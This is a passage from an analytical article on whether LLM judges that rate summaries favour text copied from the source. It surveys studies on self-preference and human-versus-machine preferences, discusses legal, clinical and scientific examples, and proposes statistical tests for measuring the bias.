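In a second test, Vasava and Jiang switched off each model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, one at a time. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30.2% of the heads that clearly affected the rating, almost five times their share under an even spread. Some pushed the rating toward the corrupted summary's score and others toward the clean one's. The concentration was weaker in Prometheus, where layers 10 to 15 contained 39.9%, about twice the even share. The final rating became visible only near the end, at layer 26 in Themis and layer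 25 in Prometheus. They found the same two layers when they repeated the tracing with the more freely worded summaries in XSum.

They argue that the judges follow a structured procedure instead of mapping surface features directly to a rating. But the procedure could still be word matching. Replacing a correct name usually removes a word that matched the article, or at least breaks up a copied run, so a judge that only matched words would also react at the changed name and search the article for it. Adding harmless synonyms to the experiment would help test this. If replacing "tenants" with "renters" lowered the rating through the same heads as a wrong name, that would be good evidence of a mechanism for source-wording bias.

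The study also left out errors that hardly changed the rating, because the formula becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. A shortcut would do the most harm on these missed errors. The results therefore describe how two small judges respond to errors they detect, but don't explain why they sometimes miss them.

### Preferences between human and machine summaries

A judge's preference for one kind of author, such as machines over humans, can be mistaken for a preference for source wording. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the machine-written summaries followed the source's order more closely than the human ones did, so a judge that favored machine style could appear to favor closeness to the source.

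Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which summaries judges prefer. Fang and colleagues collected more than 94,000 judgements and found that small judges rarely chose the human summary. Their term "overlap bias" refers to overlap with the human summary, not with the source, and they measured it as the average of four scores for shared words and phrases. When the average was above 0.5, Mistral 7B chose the machine summary less than 25% of the time, and most of its other choices depended on the order of the summaries.

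Liu and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred the human summaries to those of each model in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Human raters preferred them in 66% to 90%.

| | Fang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 |
| Sources | CNN/DM news and WikiSum | Chinese novels, research papers, sets of news articles, academic talks and EU laws |
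| Judge's task | Name the better of two summaries | Score six summaries on four qualities, then rank them |
| Human summary preferred | Rarely | 70–95% of the time |

The most important difference may be the quality of the human summaries. Fang and colleagues had no human ratings, so their judges could have been right to prefer the machine summaries. The human summaries in CNN/DM are short highlights, and some contain leftover website text. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people rated the human summaries as better, so the judges' preference for those summaries probably reflects quality.

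Source length could also explain some of the disagreement. On the shortest third of the research papers, the judges rated human summaries 0.26 points higher than the models' for faithfulness, and on the longest third the gap was 0.57 points. Short news articles may therefore give a careful human writer less of an advantage. The judges also differed in size and instructions. Larger models may detect more errors, and scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately may stop a judge from choosing the smoother text by default. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

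Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's ratings of its own summaries, but this difference does not explain the result. When they included those ratings, the lead of human-written summaries in faithfulness shrank from 0.34–0.53 points to 0.23–0.33, but it remained for all five models. Each judge supplies only a fifth of the ratings, so a change of this size implies that the judges rated their own summaries about 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than the other four judges did.

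A judge that applies a strict definition of faithfulness can also appear to prefer source wording. On the research papers, an automatic check that used only the source gave the human summaries an average score of 0.689, compared with 0.724 to 0.752 for the models' summaries. The human writers were explaining research to the public and had often added background that the papers lacked. A judge that marks down those additions is applying the definition correctly, even though its scores favour summaries that stay closer to the source.

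### Separating self-preference from quality

If a judge's own summaries copy more from the source than other models' summaries do, an evaluator could mistake self-preference for source-wording bias, or the reverse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style and the data used in a model's later training as ways to reduce self-preference. Both could also affect how closely a model's summaries follow the source.

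Measuring self-preference requires some estimate of how good the texts really are, and Wataoka and colleagues used people's choices. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference of 52 percentage points suggests a strong bias but may overstate it. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and some of its 278 losses were probably close calls or mistakes by the human rater, where a fair judge would often disagree with people too.

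Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, developed a statistical method that allows for differences in quality. They had nine models answer 596 prompts, including 200 requests to summarise news articles. The same nine models and three human raters then scored every answer on up to six qualities, one of them faithfulness. The score that judge $j$ gives a text is modelled as

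$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_{F(j)} \cdot \text{family} + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

$S$ is the average human score for the text, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow it. The term $\delta_j$ accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is in general, and $\eta_d$ for whether judges tend to score a quality higher or lower than others. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 if it didn't, so $\gamma_j$ is the judge's self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it, such as an older Claude model when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the judge. The constant $\alpha$ applies to all scores, and $\epsilon$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

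The human score prevents the method from confusing quality with bias. In the paper's illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The table applies these values to three cases:

| Judge's own text | Human score: own, other | Judge's score: own, other | Gap in judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Equally good | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.25 |
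| Better | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.73, 0.24 | 0.49 |

The bias is 0.25 in every row, but someone who saw only the judge's scores would estimate almost none in the first row and about twice the true amount in the last.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and that both the GPT and Claude judges favoured related models. Most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low on faithfulness. The effects were often small, but a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the difference in quality between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates.

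The method depends on accurate human scores. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was low (0.28). If the raters' average misses real differences in quality, those differences can appear in the equation as self-preference.

It also assumes that people share any other preferences the judge has, which is a problem if the judge has source-wording bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points as coverage rises from 0 to 1, people don't, and the judge's own summaries have a coverage 0.3 higher than other models' summaries. The judge will then score its own summaries 0.03 points too high even if it has no self-preference, and $\gamma_j$ will include the whole 0.03. With coverage as another term, the equation could estimate the two biases separately, provided that coverage also varies among each model's summaries.

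## What goes wrong where exact phrasing matters?

In law, medicine and science, changing one word can alter a tenant's rights, a patient's dose or the scope of a finding. An LLM judge can err by trusting wording because it is close to the source, or by accepting wording that has drifted too far from it. Several studies have measured how well LLM judges agree with lawyers, doctors and other experts, but direct tests of source-wording bias on summaries in these fields appear scarce, so many of the dangers are plausible but unmeasured.

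### Three mistakes about one lease

The rule on subletting shows three different mistakes. The source is again "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord."

| | Summary | Coverage | Faithful? | Judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | "Tenants may not sublet the flat without spoken consent from the landlord." | 0.92 | No | Passes it |
| Plain version | "You can't rent the flat to somebody else unless your landlord agrees in writing." | 0.21 | Yes | Marks it down |
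| Loose paraphrase | "You can't let somebody else live in the flat unless your landlord agrees in writing." | 0.20 | No | Passes it |

The loose paraphrase is wrong because "sublet" has a technical meaning. A tenant sublets by granting a tenancy to someone else, usually for rent. A partner who moves in isn't normally a subtenant, so the paraphrase forbids something the lease allows.

Source-wording bias could cause a judge to pass the altered copy or mark down the plain version. ChatGPT may have made the first mistake in 2023, when it passed the summary that lacked "half of". A judge that passes the loose paraphrase has the opposite problem of being too tolerant of new wording.

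Correcting one mistake can therefore make another worse. Suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 5, and an evaluator tries to remove the bias by adding half a point to every freely worded summary. With some invented scores, the result would be:

| | Correct verdict | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | Fail | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Plain version | Pass | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Loose paraphrase | Fail | 3.6 | 4.1 |

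With the correction, the plain version passes, but so does the loose paraphrase. No adjustment based on coverage could separate them, because their coverage is almost the same. Instructing the judge to ignore differences in wording might have the same effect, and instructing it to insist on the source's terms might have the opposite effect.

### Duties, exceptions and defined terms

In a contract, "shall" usually imposes a duty and "may" gives a choice. Changing "shall" to "may" in "The landlord shall return the deposit within 14 days" takes a right away from the tenant. Replacing "shall" with "must" is usually correct, and many guides to plain drafting recommend it. A judge that only compared words would treat the two changes alike, because each replaces a single word.

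Summaries can easily drop exceptions because the sentence still reads well without them. Suppose an insurance policy covers "water damage except damage caused by flooding", and a summary lists "water damage" as covered. The summary's wording comes straight from the source, but it wrongly implies that the policy covers flooding. LLM judges did little better than chance at noticing deletions from clinical notes, which suggests that they might miss dropped exceptions too. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, since a legal exception may be easier to notice than a missing detail in a medical record.

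Defined terms create a different problem. A contract might define "Business Day" as a day on which banks in London are open. Changing "within five Business Days" to "within five weekdays" in a summary includes public holidays in the count and can make the deadline too early. To notice this, the judge has to find the definition, which may be many pages away and may not contain the word "weekday". Copying the exact term avoids the error, but a reader who never sees the definition may still get the date wrong.

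### LLM judges compared with lawyers

The best evidence on legal summaries comes from *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), in which second- and third-year law students compared summaries of US Supreme Court opinions, five for each opinion. One was the official syllabus, written by a lawyer employed by the Court and approved by the Justices. Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and Oyez, a public website about the Court, supplied one each. GPT-4 Turbo and a version of Mistral 7B trained on syllabuses wrote the other two. The students ranked the summaries on completeness, relevance, clarity and style, and separately counted false statements.

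The LLM judge was G-Eval, running on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Overall, its scores matched the students' rankings no better than ROUGE and BERTScore, even though those metrics only compared each summary with the official syllabus. G-Eval matched the rankings better on clarity, and ROUGE matched them better on completeness.

G-Eval also rated consistency with the opinion, on the 33 cases that the students had read:

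| Summary | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4 |
| Official syllabus | 4.1 |
| Westlaw | 3.8 |
| Oyez | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on syllabuses | 3.1 |

The official syllabuses had the highest share of words that also appeared in the opinion. A judge that relied mainly on shared words should have ranked them first, but the actual judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. This is some evidence against a strong source-wording bias. However, the judge was also a GPT-4 model, so self-preference could have hidden a weaker bias.

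Mistral's low score is harder to interpret. Its summaries had the highest share of new words, 41.7%, but the students also found errors in about a fifth of them. Either could have lowered the score.

One of GPT-4 Turbo's errors shows how a loose paraphrase can mislead in law. The Supreme Court had reversed a lower court's judgment because of a separate constitutional issue, but GPT-4 Turbo's summary wrongly described the Court as having rejected the lower court's reasoning. "Reversed" and "rejected" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but a lawyer who relied on the summary might wrongly conclude that the lower court's argument was no longer good law. Heddaya and colleagues do not report whether G-Eval caught this error.

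Some evaluators tell LLM judges to accept rewording in summaries of legal texts. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) used GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model to decide whether 1,600 summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions included each decision's facts and legal reasoning. An element counted as included if the summary conveyed its meaning, even in a paraphrase. This is a sensible way to measure completeness, but a lenient judge could count a legal test as present when the summary states it too loosely to be correct.

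Disagreement among lawyers makes LLM judges harder to assess. In *BriefMe* (2025), an LLM judge and legal experts rated summaries of legal arguments from 1 to 5, and the experts often disagreed. One of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, then scored all the ratings for fairness. The LLM judge averaged 4.6 out of 5, while individual experts averaged between 2.4 and 4.2. This suggests that the judge's ratings were at least defensible, but the fairness scores are one reviewer's opinion. The summary ratings also measured how good the legal argument was, so a high rating did not necessarily mean that the summary was faithful.

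The evidence that rewording legal text causes scoring problems is clearer for older metrics, several of which gave much lower scores to paraphrased summaries of human rights judgments.

### Other legal tasks

The most striking disagreement between an LLM judge and lawyers comes from an exam, not from summaries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment in a fictional case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

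| Model that wrote the judgment | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | The same: GPT-4o | Total out of 100: committee | The same: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. The two agreed fairly well on language and style, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 to each. They differed almost entirely on substance. The committee found irrelevant and non-existent provisions, and said that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that was not in the case. GPT-4.1's text looked so professional that even the committee at first took it for a sound judgment.

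This is measured evidence that an LLM judge can give high marks to legally worthless text, but it covers only three texts and one judge model from 2024. GPT-4o was also marking legal reasoning, and it might do better at the narrower task of checking a summary against its source. The results can't show whether GPT-4o prefers source wording, because the study did not vary how closely the judgments followed the case documents.

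Two other studies found smaller disagreements. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an LLM judge and four legal experts assessed generated appeal judgments in 50 cases. The judge's and experts' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 for whether the verdict was right, but only 0.45 for whether the facts were consistent. The second result was the weakest, and it concerns the quality closest to faithfulness, though the paper describes the agreement as robust.

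The other study, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), compared legal answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lawyers rated GPT-4.1 mini significantly higher overall and on factual accuracy. The LLM judge's scores did not show this preference. Gemini's average was slightly higher, 3.77 against 3.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

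### Clinical summaries

Some of the strongest agreement between LLM judges and experts comes from medicine. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested judges on summaries of patients' earlier medical visits. Seven doctors had rated the summaries using the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire that covers accuracy, completeness, organization and six other qualities. The best judge was the January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini with five examples in the prompt, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the doctors on 40 test summaries. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with about 10 minutes of a doctor's time.

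The intraclass correlation in this study measures consistency, not whether the scores are equal:

$$\text{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{MS_{\text{items}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{MS_{\text{items}}}$$

$MS_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the rated items differ. $MS_{\text{residual}}$ measures the disagreement between raters that remains after removing differences in their overall leniency. Like Pearson's correlation, the coefficient therefore doesn't fall if the judge scores everything a point too high.

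The scores o3-mini gave typically matched the doctors' or were one point higher. In an accuracy rating, one point could be the difference between a safe summary and one with a serious error.

The coefficient also measures the reliability of the doctors' and the judge's scores combined, which is higher than the agreement between them. With two sets of scores, 0.818 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.818/(2 − 0.818) = 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, which does penalize differences in leniency, was similar at 0.677. On a second task, summarizing patients' current diagnoses, o3-mini's intraclass correlation fell to 0.710. These figures combine several qualities, so they don't show how well the judge assessed accuracy alone.

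Results were less encouraging in a larger study, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026), which compared six open-weight judges with experts on German hospital texts. The study examined accuracy separately for one of the best judges, gpt-oss-120b with examples in its prompt. On a five-point scale, this judge rated the accuracy of report summaries 0.66 points too high on average, and that of nursing summaries 0.56 too high.

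Researchers also tested whether LLM judges could detect errors in letters to cancer patients. With detailed rules in its prompt, Qwen3-235B found 90% of the errors that experts had called major or critical (confidence interval 82% to 95%). At the other extreme, MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, found 13% with the same kind of prompt.

The detailed rules raised Qwen3-235B's error detection rate by about 10 percentage points, but the model also rejected so many correct passages that its overall agreement with the experts was the lowest of all the judges tested. When the judges had to give ratings instead, similar rules made every model less accurate. Writing out what counts as an error may therefore help a judge catch harmful wording in one task but make its scores worse in another.

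Every judge also favoured machine-written discharge summaries when Pakull and colleagues reversed the order of the texts. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 66.3%. Pakull and colleagues attribute this to surface features that LLM texts share. They did not test whether closeness to the patient's record was one of these features.

### Agreement without fact checking

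A judge can agree closely with experts about faithfulness without distinguishing it from other qualities. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, published in September 2026, used a panel of three LLM judges to rate 80 summaries. The panel's consistency ratings correlated at 0.87 with the experts' ratings, slightly higher than the 0.84 correlation between an individual expert and the others.

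But the panel's ratings of each quality correlated almost as strongly with experts' ratings of *different* qualities, at 0.85 on average. All four of the panel's ratings seem to have measured general quality, which varied widely because the summaries came from methods ranging from simple word counts to modern language models. A fluent, well-organized summary with a wrong dose could still score well for consistency.

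Keyword matching can also produce rankings similar to an LLM judge's. In a competition for summarizing doctor-patient conversations, Gemma 4 31B split each summary into claims and checked them against the transcript. An automatic metric compared the medical terms in the summaries with those in reference notes written by another LLM. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between the two methods' scores across 21 entries.

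The paper reasonably cites this as support for the keyword metric, since better systems probably include more correct terms and invent fewer facts. But the correlation compares whole systems, so it can't show that Gemma detected when a summary changed a "no" or a "possibly". The paper states that agreement on individual notes may be weaker.

### Doses, negation and certainty

A clinical summary can copy its source almost word for word and still change many of the details. "0.5 mg" and "5 mg" differ by a zero and a decimal point. "No sign of a fracture on the X-ray" allows for a fracture that the X-ray missed, while "no fracture" rules it out. "Pneumonia is unlikely" and "pneumonia has been excluded" may lead to different treatment. A judge that relied on shared wording would tend to miss such changes. Researchers have measured only some of this risk.

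The closest evidence on doses comes from a test of AI agents working with patients' electronic records. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) created 416 faulty records by planting eight kinds of error in correct records of the agents' work. Six open-weight LLM judges had the most trouble detecting wrongly reported clinical values. Showing them the agent's reasoning lowered their detection rate for these errors by 18 percentage points, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value look justified.

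The judges were much more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct cases as unsafe. A judge scoring a summary normally has the source, which should help.

People also struggle with small medical substitutions. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (October 2026), an LLM played patients with known medical profiles. The researchers subtly altered 292 of the 1,786 medical concepts the simulated patients mentioned. Human annotators and an LLM judge then compared the concepts with the profiles.

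| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | All concepts | Altered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Between people and the LLM judge | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Both the judge and the people did worse on the altered concepts, so small substitutions are evidently hard for people as well as LLMs to judge. Kappa may exaggerate the drop, since the $F_1$ score for agreement between people and the judge fell less, from 0.93 to 0.77.

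Separate figures for negation and certainty in clinical summaries are harder to find. Ramprasad and Wallace's negation test kept the meaning the same, so it could reveal only whether judges wrongly penalize faithful summaries. It remains unclear whether a current judge would detect a missing "no" or "possibly" in a discharge summary.

### Plain-language versions

A preference for source wording could do the most harm to good plain-language summaries, because they are meant to replace the source's terms. But some replacements change the meaning. In cancer trials, "progression-free survival" is the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. If a trial found longer progression-free survival, a summary that says "patients lived longer" makes a claim the trial may not support.

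*Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) warns of two problems with older metrics: systems can get high faithfulness scores by changing very little, and question-answering metrics may fail to recognize a correct synonym. *FactPICO* (2024) tested metrics on plain-language summaries of medical trials by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca. Existing metrics matched expert judgments of which systems were more factual, but not of which individual summaries were, so they would be little help to a hospital checking one leaflet.

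A newer LLM judge did much better on individual claims. *ReLay* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to split plain-language summaries of medical research into claims that restated the source and claims that added background to help the reader. GPT-5.2 checked the restatements against the source and rated each as totally, partially or not supported. Separating the two kinds of claims keeps helpful explanations from being counted as unfaithful additions.

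Three medical annotators checked 77 claims, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on 90.9% of them. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90%. This is good evidence that a recent judge can handle plain language about as consistently as people do. With only 77 claims, though, the true rate could be from about 82% to 96%. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the seven disagreements were rejected paraphrases or accepted errors.

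Using several judges may reduce false passes. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (June 2026) compared five LLMs with human experts at checking individual facts in summaries of cancer research, including plain-language summaries. The models' combined verdict agreed best with the experts' (kappa = 0.67) when at least four of the five had to accept a fact. As the number of models increased, they accepted a smaller proportion of the facts that the experts considered unsupported.

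Requiring more votes probably also rejects more correct paraphrases, especially if the models share a preference for source wording. The experts are an imperfect guide too, since their agreement with each other was 0.43 on one set of summaries and 0.36 on its plain-language versions. The gap is within the margin of error, but plain versions could plausibly be harder to judge because an expert has to decide how much precision a lay reader needs.

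### Widened scientific claims

Scientific summaries often drop the words that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already stated a finding as a general truth, in the present tense or as a recommendation. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts did the same.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt to work step by step | Prompt to avoid inaccuracies |
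|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made all three models generalize more. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, whereas Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 69% to 73% of cases. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized summary by 76%.

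Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. They report that the LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. This figure is an odds ratio, 4.85, which exaggerates the difference if we read it as a ratio of probabilities. For example, ChatGPT-4o's rate of 65% with the simple prompt is 3.25 times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds ratio is (65/35)/(20/80) = 7.4.

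These results show that many LLMs widened scientific claims as of March 2025, but not that patients were harmed, that every widened claim was false, or that LLM judges would have missed the change.

Some judges may miss a change in phrasing that makes a claim broader than its source. Suppose a source says "The treatment reduced relapse in 60% of the 84 adults studied", and the summary says "The treatment reduces relapse in adults." The summary drops the percentage and the sample and changes the tense, but five of its six words appear in the source, which gives it a coverage of 0.83. A judge that relied on wording would probably pass it. Themis, one of the small judges that Vasava and Jiang studied, also treated a wrong tense as a minor fault.

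A stricter prompt can make a judge reject unsupported generalizations, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Asgari and colleagues' checks. But without expert labels for each generalization, we can't tell how many of those rejections were mistakes.

Loose paraphrase is a risk in science too, and readers may like the result. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from different scientific fields found an LLM's simplified version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgements. Some of the simplifications lost precision by replacing terms such as "NP-hard" and "latent variables" with generic phrases. "NP-hard" refers to a mathematically defined class of computing problems, so "very difficult" does not mean the same thing. Experts then edited the simplified texts to preserve their scientific meaning. An LLM judge that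 scored the unedited versions as the readers did would have rewarded the loss of precision.

Researchers are only beginning to test whether judges notice when a summary drops a qualification. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes finance texts designed to make summarizers drop qualifications, such as a claim limited to retail clients in one region during one quarter. GPT-4.1 then checked the summaries against the texts and labeled them. This could help researchers study how often summarizers overgeneralize, but it can't show how often GPT-4.1 misses a dropped qualification, because GPT-4.1 would label each summary it got wrong in this way as faithful.

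## How can an evaluator detect and reduce the bias?

To test whether a judge favours source wording, an evaluator needs summaries whose faithfulness people have already determined, because the judge's own labels can't be used to find its mistakes. The simplest way to get such summaries is to write them for the test.

### A test with four summaries

For each source, the evaluator writes a faithful and an unfaithful summary in wording close to the source, then writes both again in distant wording. For the rule "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written consent from the landlord", the four could be:

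| | Summary | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close | "Tenants may not sublet the flat without written permission from the landlord." | 0.92 | 6.1 |
| Faithful, distant | "Renters have to get the landlord's permission in writing before they sublet." | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Unfaithful, close | "Tenants may not sublet the flat without spoken consent from the landlord." | 0.92 | 5.4 |
| Unfaithful, distant | "Renters have to get the landlord's spoken permission before they sublet." | 0.18 | 0.18 |

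Both unfaithful versions contain the same error, and all four versions are 11 or 12 words long. The faithful close version changes one word harmlessly so that its runs of copied words are about as long as those in the altered copy.

The full test has five steps:

1. Collect sources like those the judge will see in practice, including long ones.
2. Write the four summaries of each, using people or a model unrelated to the judge. Vary the errors across sources, so that some change a number, some a negation and some a "may".
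3. Show the summaries to at least two experts in random order, without labels. Rewrite or drop any set on which they disagree.
4. Have the judge score each summary separately, using its normal prompt and a few rephrasings.
5. Average the scores for each of the four types.

In step 3, the experts need a way to say that a case is unclear. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotator the option "Unclear/fragment".

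Suppose the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, are:

| | Close wording | Distant wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfaithful | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 1.8 | |

The effect of each factor is the average of its two differences:

$$\text{wording} = \frac{0.6 + 1.2}{2} = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{1.2 + 1.8}{2} = 1.5$$

This judge does give faithful summaries higher scores, but close wording raises scores more than half as much as faithfulness does. The gap between its scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries is also smaller when the wording is close to the source (1.2 points) than when it is distant (1.8 points), as we'd expect if copied words hid some of the errors.

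The bias matters most when a faithful paraphrase competes with an altered copy, because the paraphrase leads by only 0.6 points (4.2 against 3.6). If the scores for each type of summary are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the judge will rank the altered copy higher about 30% of the time. It would rank an unfaithful summary above a faithful one about 14% of the time if both were close to the source's wording, and 6% if both were distant from it.

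With the same standard deviation and 50 sources, the standard error of the wording effect is 0.8/√50, or 0.11. An effect of 0.9 would be easy to detect, but one of 0.2 would be borderline. The 0.6-point gap between 1.2 and 1.8 has a standard error twice as large, 0.23, because it is a difference between two differences.

A ceiling effect could also explain that gap. Faithful close summaries already average 4.8 out of 5, so they have little room to score higher. Repeating the test with probability-weighted scores or pairwise choices would show whether the gap depends on the ceiling.

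Labeling mistakes can also produce a wording effect. If experts missed an error in one in ten of the "faithful" paraphrases, a judge that detected those errors would lower that group's average score by about 0.18 points (a tenth of 1.8).

An evaluator can check how much of the preference depends on the source by having the judge score the same summaries without it. Copied sentences may be more fluent than paraphrases, so a judge could prefer them even without seeing the source. If close wording raises scores by 0.9 points with the source and 0.3 without it, about 0.6 points depend on the source. Low scores without the source would mean little, because judges that can't see it tend to reject most sentences. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of correct sentences in news summaries when it couldn't see the article, and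 31% when it could.

### A regression on existing scores

Writing and checking four summaries for every source takes time. A cheaper test uses a collection such as SummEval, where people have already rated the summaries. The evaluator has the judge score them, measures their density, and fits the equation

$$J_i = \beta_0 + \beta_F F_i + \beta_W W_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the judge's score for summary $i$, $F_i$ is the human faithfulness score, $W_i$ is density, and $\epsilon_i$ is the residual. If $\beta_W$ is positive, the judge gives higher scores to summaries that copy more, even when people rated them as equally faithful. The logarithm of density usually works better because a few summaries with very long copied passages would otherwise dominate the result. Adding an $F_i W_i$ term tests whether the judge is worse at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones when their wording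 is close to the source.

The equation also needs terms for the summary's length and for each source, since some sources are easier to summarize faithfully than others. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a general framework for measuring judges' biases with Bayesian regression models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a method for self-preference with the same structure as the equation above, with human scores as a proxy for true quality.

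### How noisy human scores create a false effect

Suppose two summaries both have a human score of 4, and one copies much more from the source. Human scores are imperfect, and summaries that copy more are more faithful on average, so the one that copies more is probably slightly more faithful than its score indicates. A judge that detected the difference would correctly rate it higher, but this would appear in the regression as a preference for source wording.

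We can calculate the size of the error. Let $r$ be the correlation between density and true faithfulness, and let $\lambda$ be the reliability of the human scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects true faithfulness and not random noise. If a perfect judge's scores equal true faithfulness, and both those scores and density have a standard deviation of 1, the regression gives

$$\beta_W = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

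The correct answer is zero. With $r = 0.4$, close to the correlation that Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found between density and human ratings, the results are:

| Reliability of the human scores | Apparent effect of density |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |

Low reliability is realistic, since the three raters in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54, and a perfect judge would appear to add 0.20 standard deviations to its scores for each standard deviation of density.

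The regression can also underestimate the judge's bias. If the human raters also favour copied wording, their scores already include some of the same bias. Adding raters reduces random noise but does not remove a preference they share. The regression is therefore best used for screening. A result near zero is weak evidence that the judge has little bias, and a positive result is a reason to run the four-summary test.

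### What a general audit would miss

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking that the judge scores the same text consistently, comparing its verdicts with experts' using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several judges. The advice names several biases, including preferences for long answers, good grammar and tidy formatting, but Lagonsin does not report a preference for source wording among them.

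A judge with source-wording bias could easily pass the first check, because it can favour copied text every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgements and found that a judge can be highly consistent across repeats and still be biased.

Norman and colleagues also support the second check, since they found that plain agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. But correcting for chance doesn't remove the credit a judge gets for favouring copied text. Suppose again that 45 of 50 closely worded summaries are faithful, and 35 of 50 freely worded ones. A judge that passes every closely worded summary and rejects every freely worded one agrees with the experts on 45 + 15 = 60 of 100 summaries. Chance alone would produce 50 agreements, so Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.2. The judge gets this low but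 positive score without checking a single fact. Calculating kappa separately for closely and freely worded summaries would reveal the problem, because kappa would be zero in both groups.

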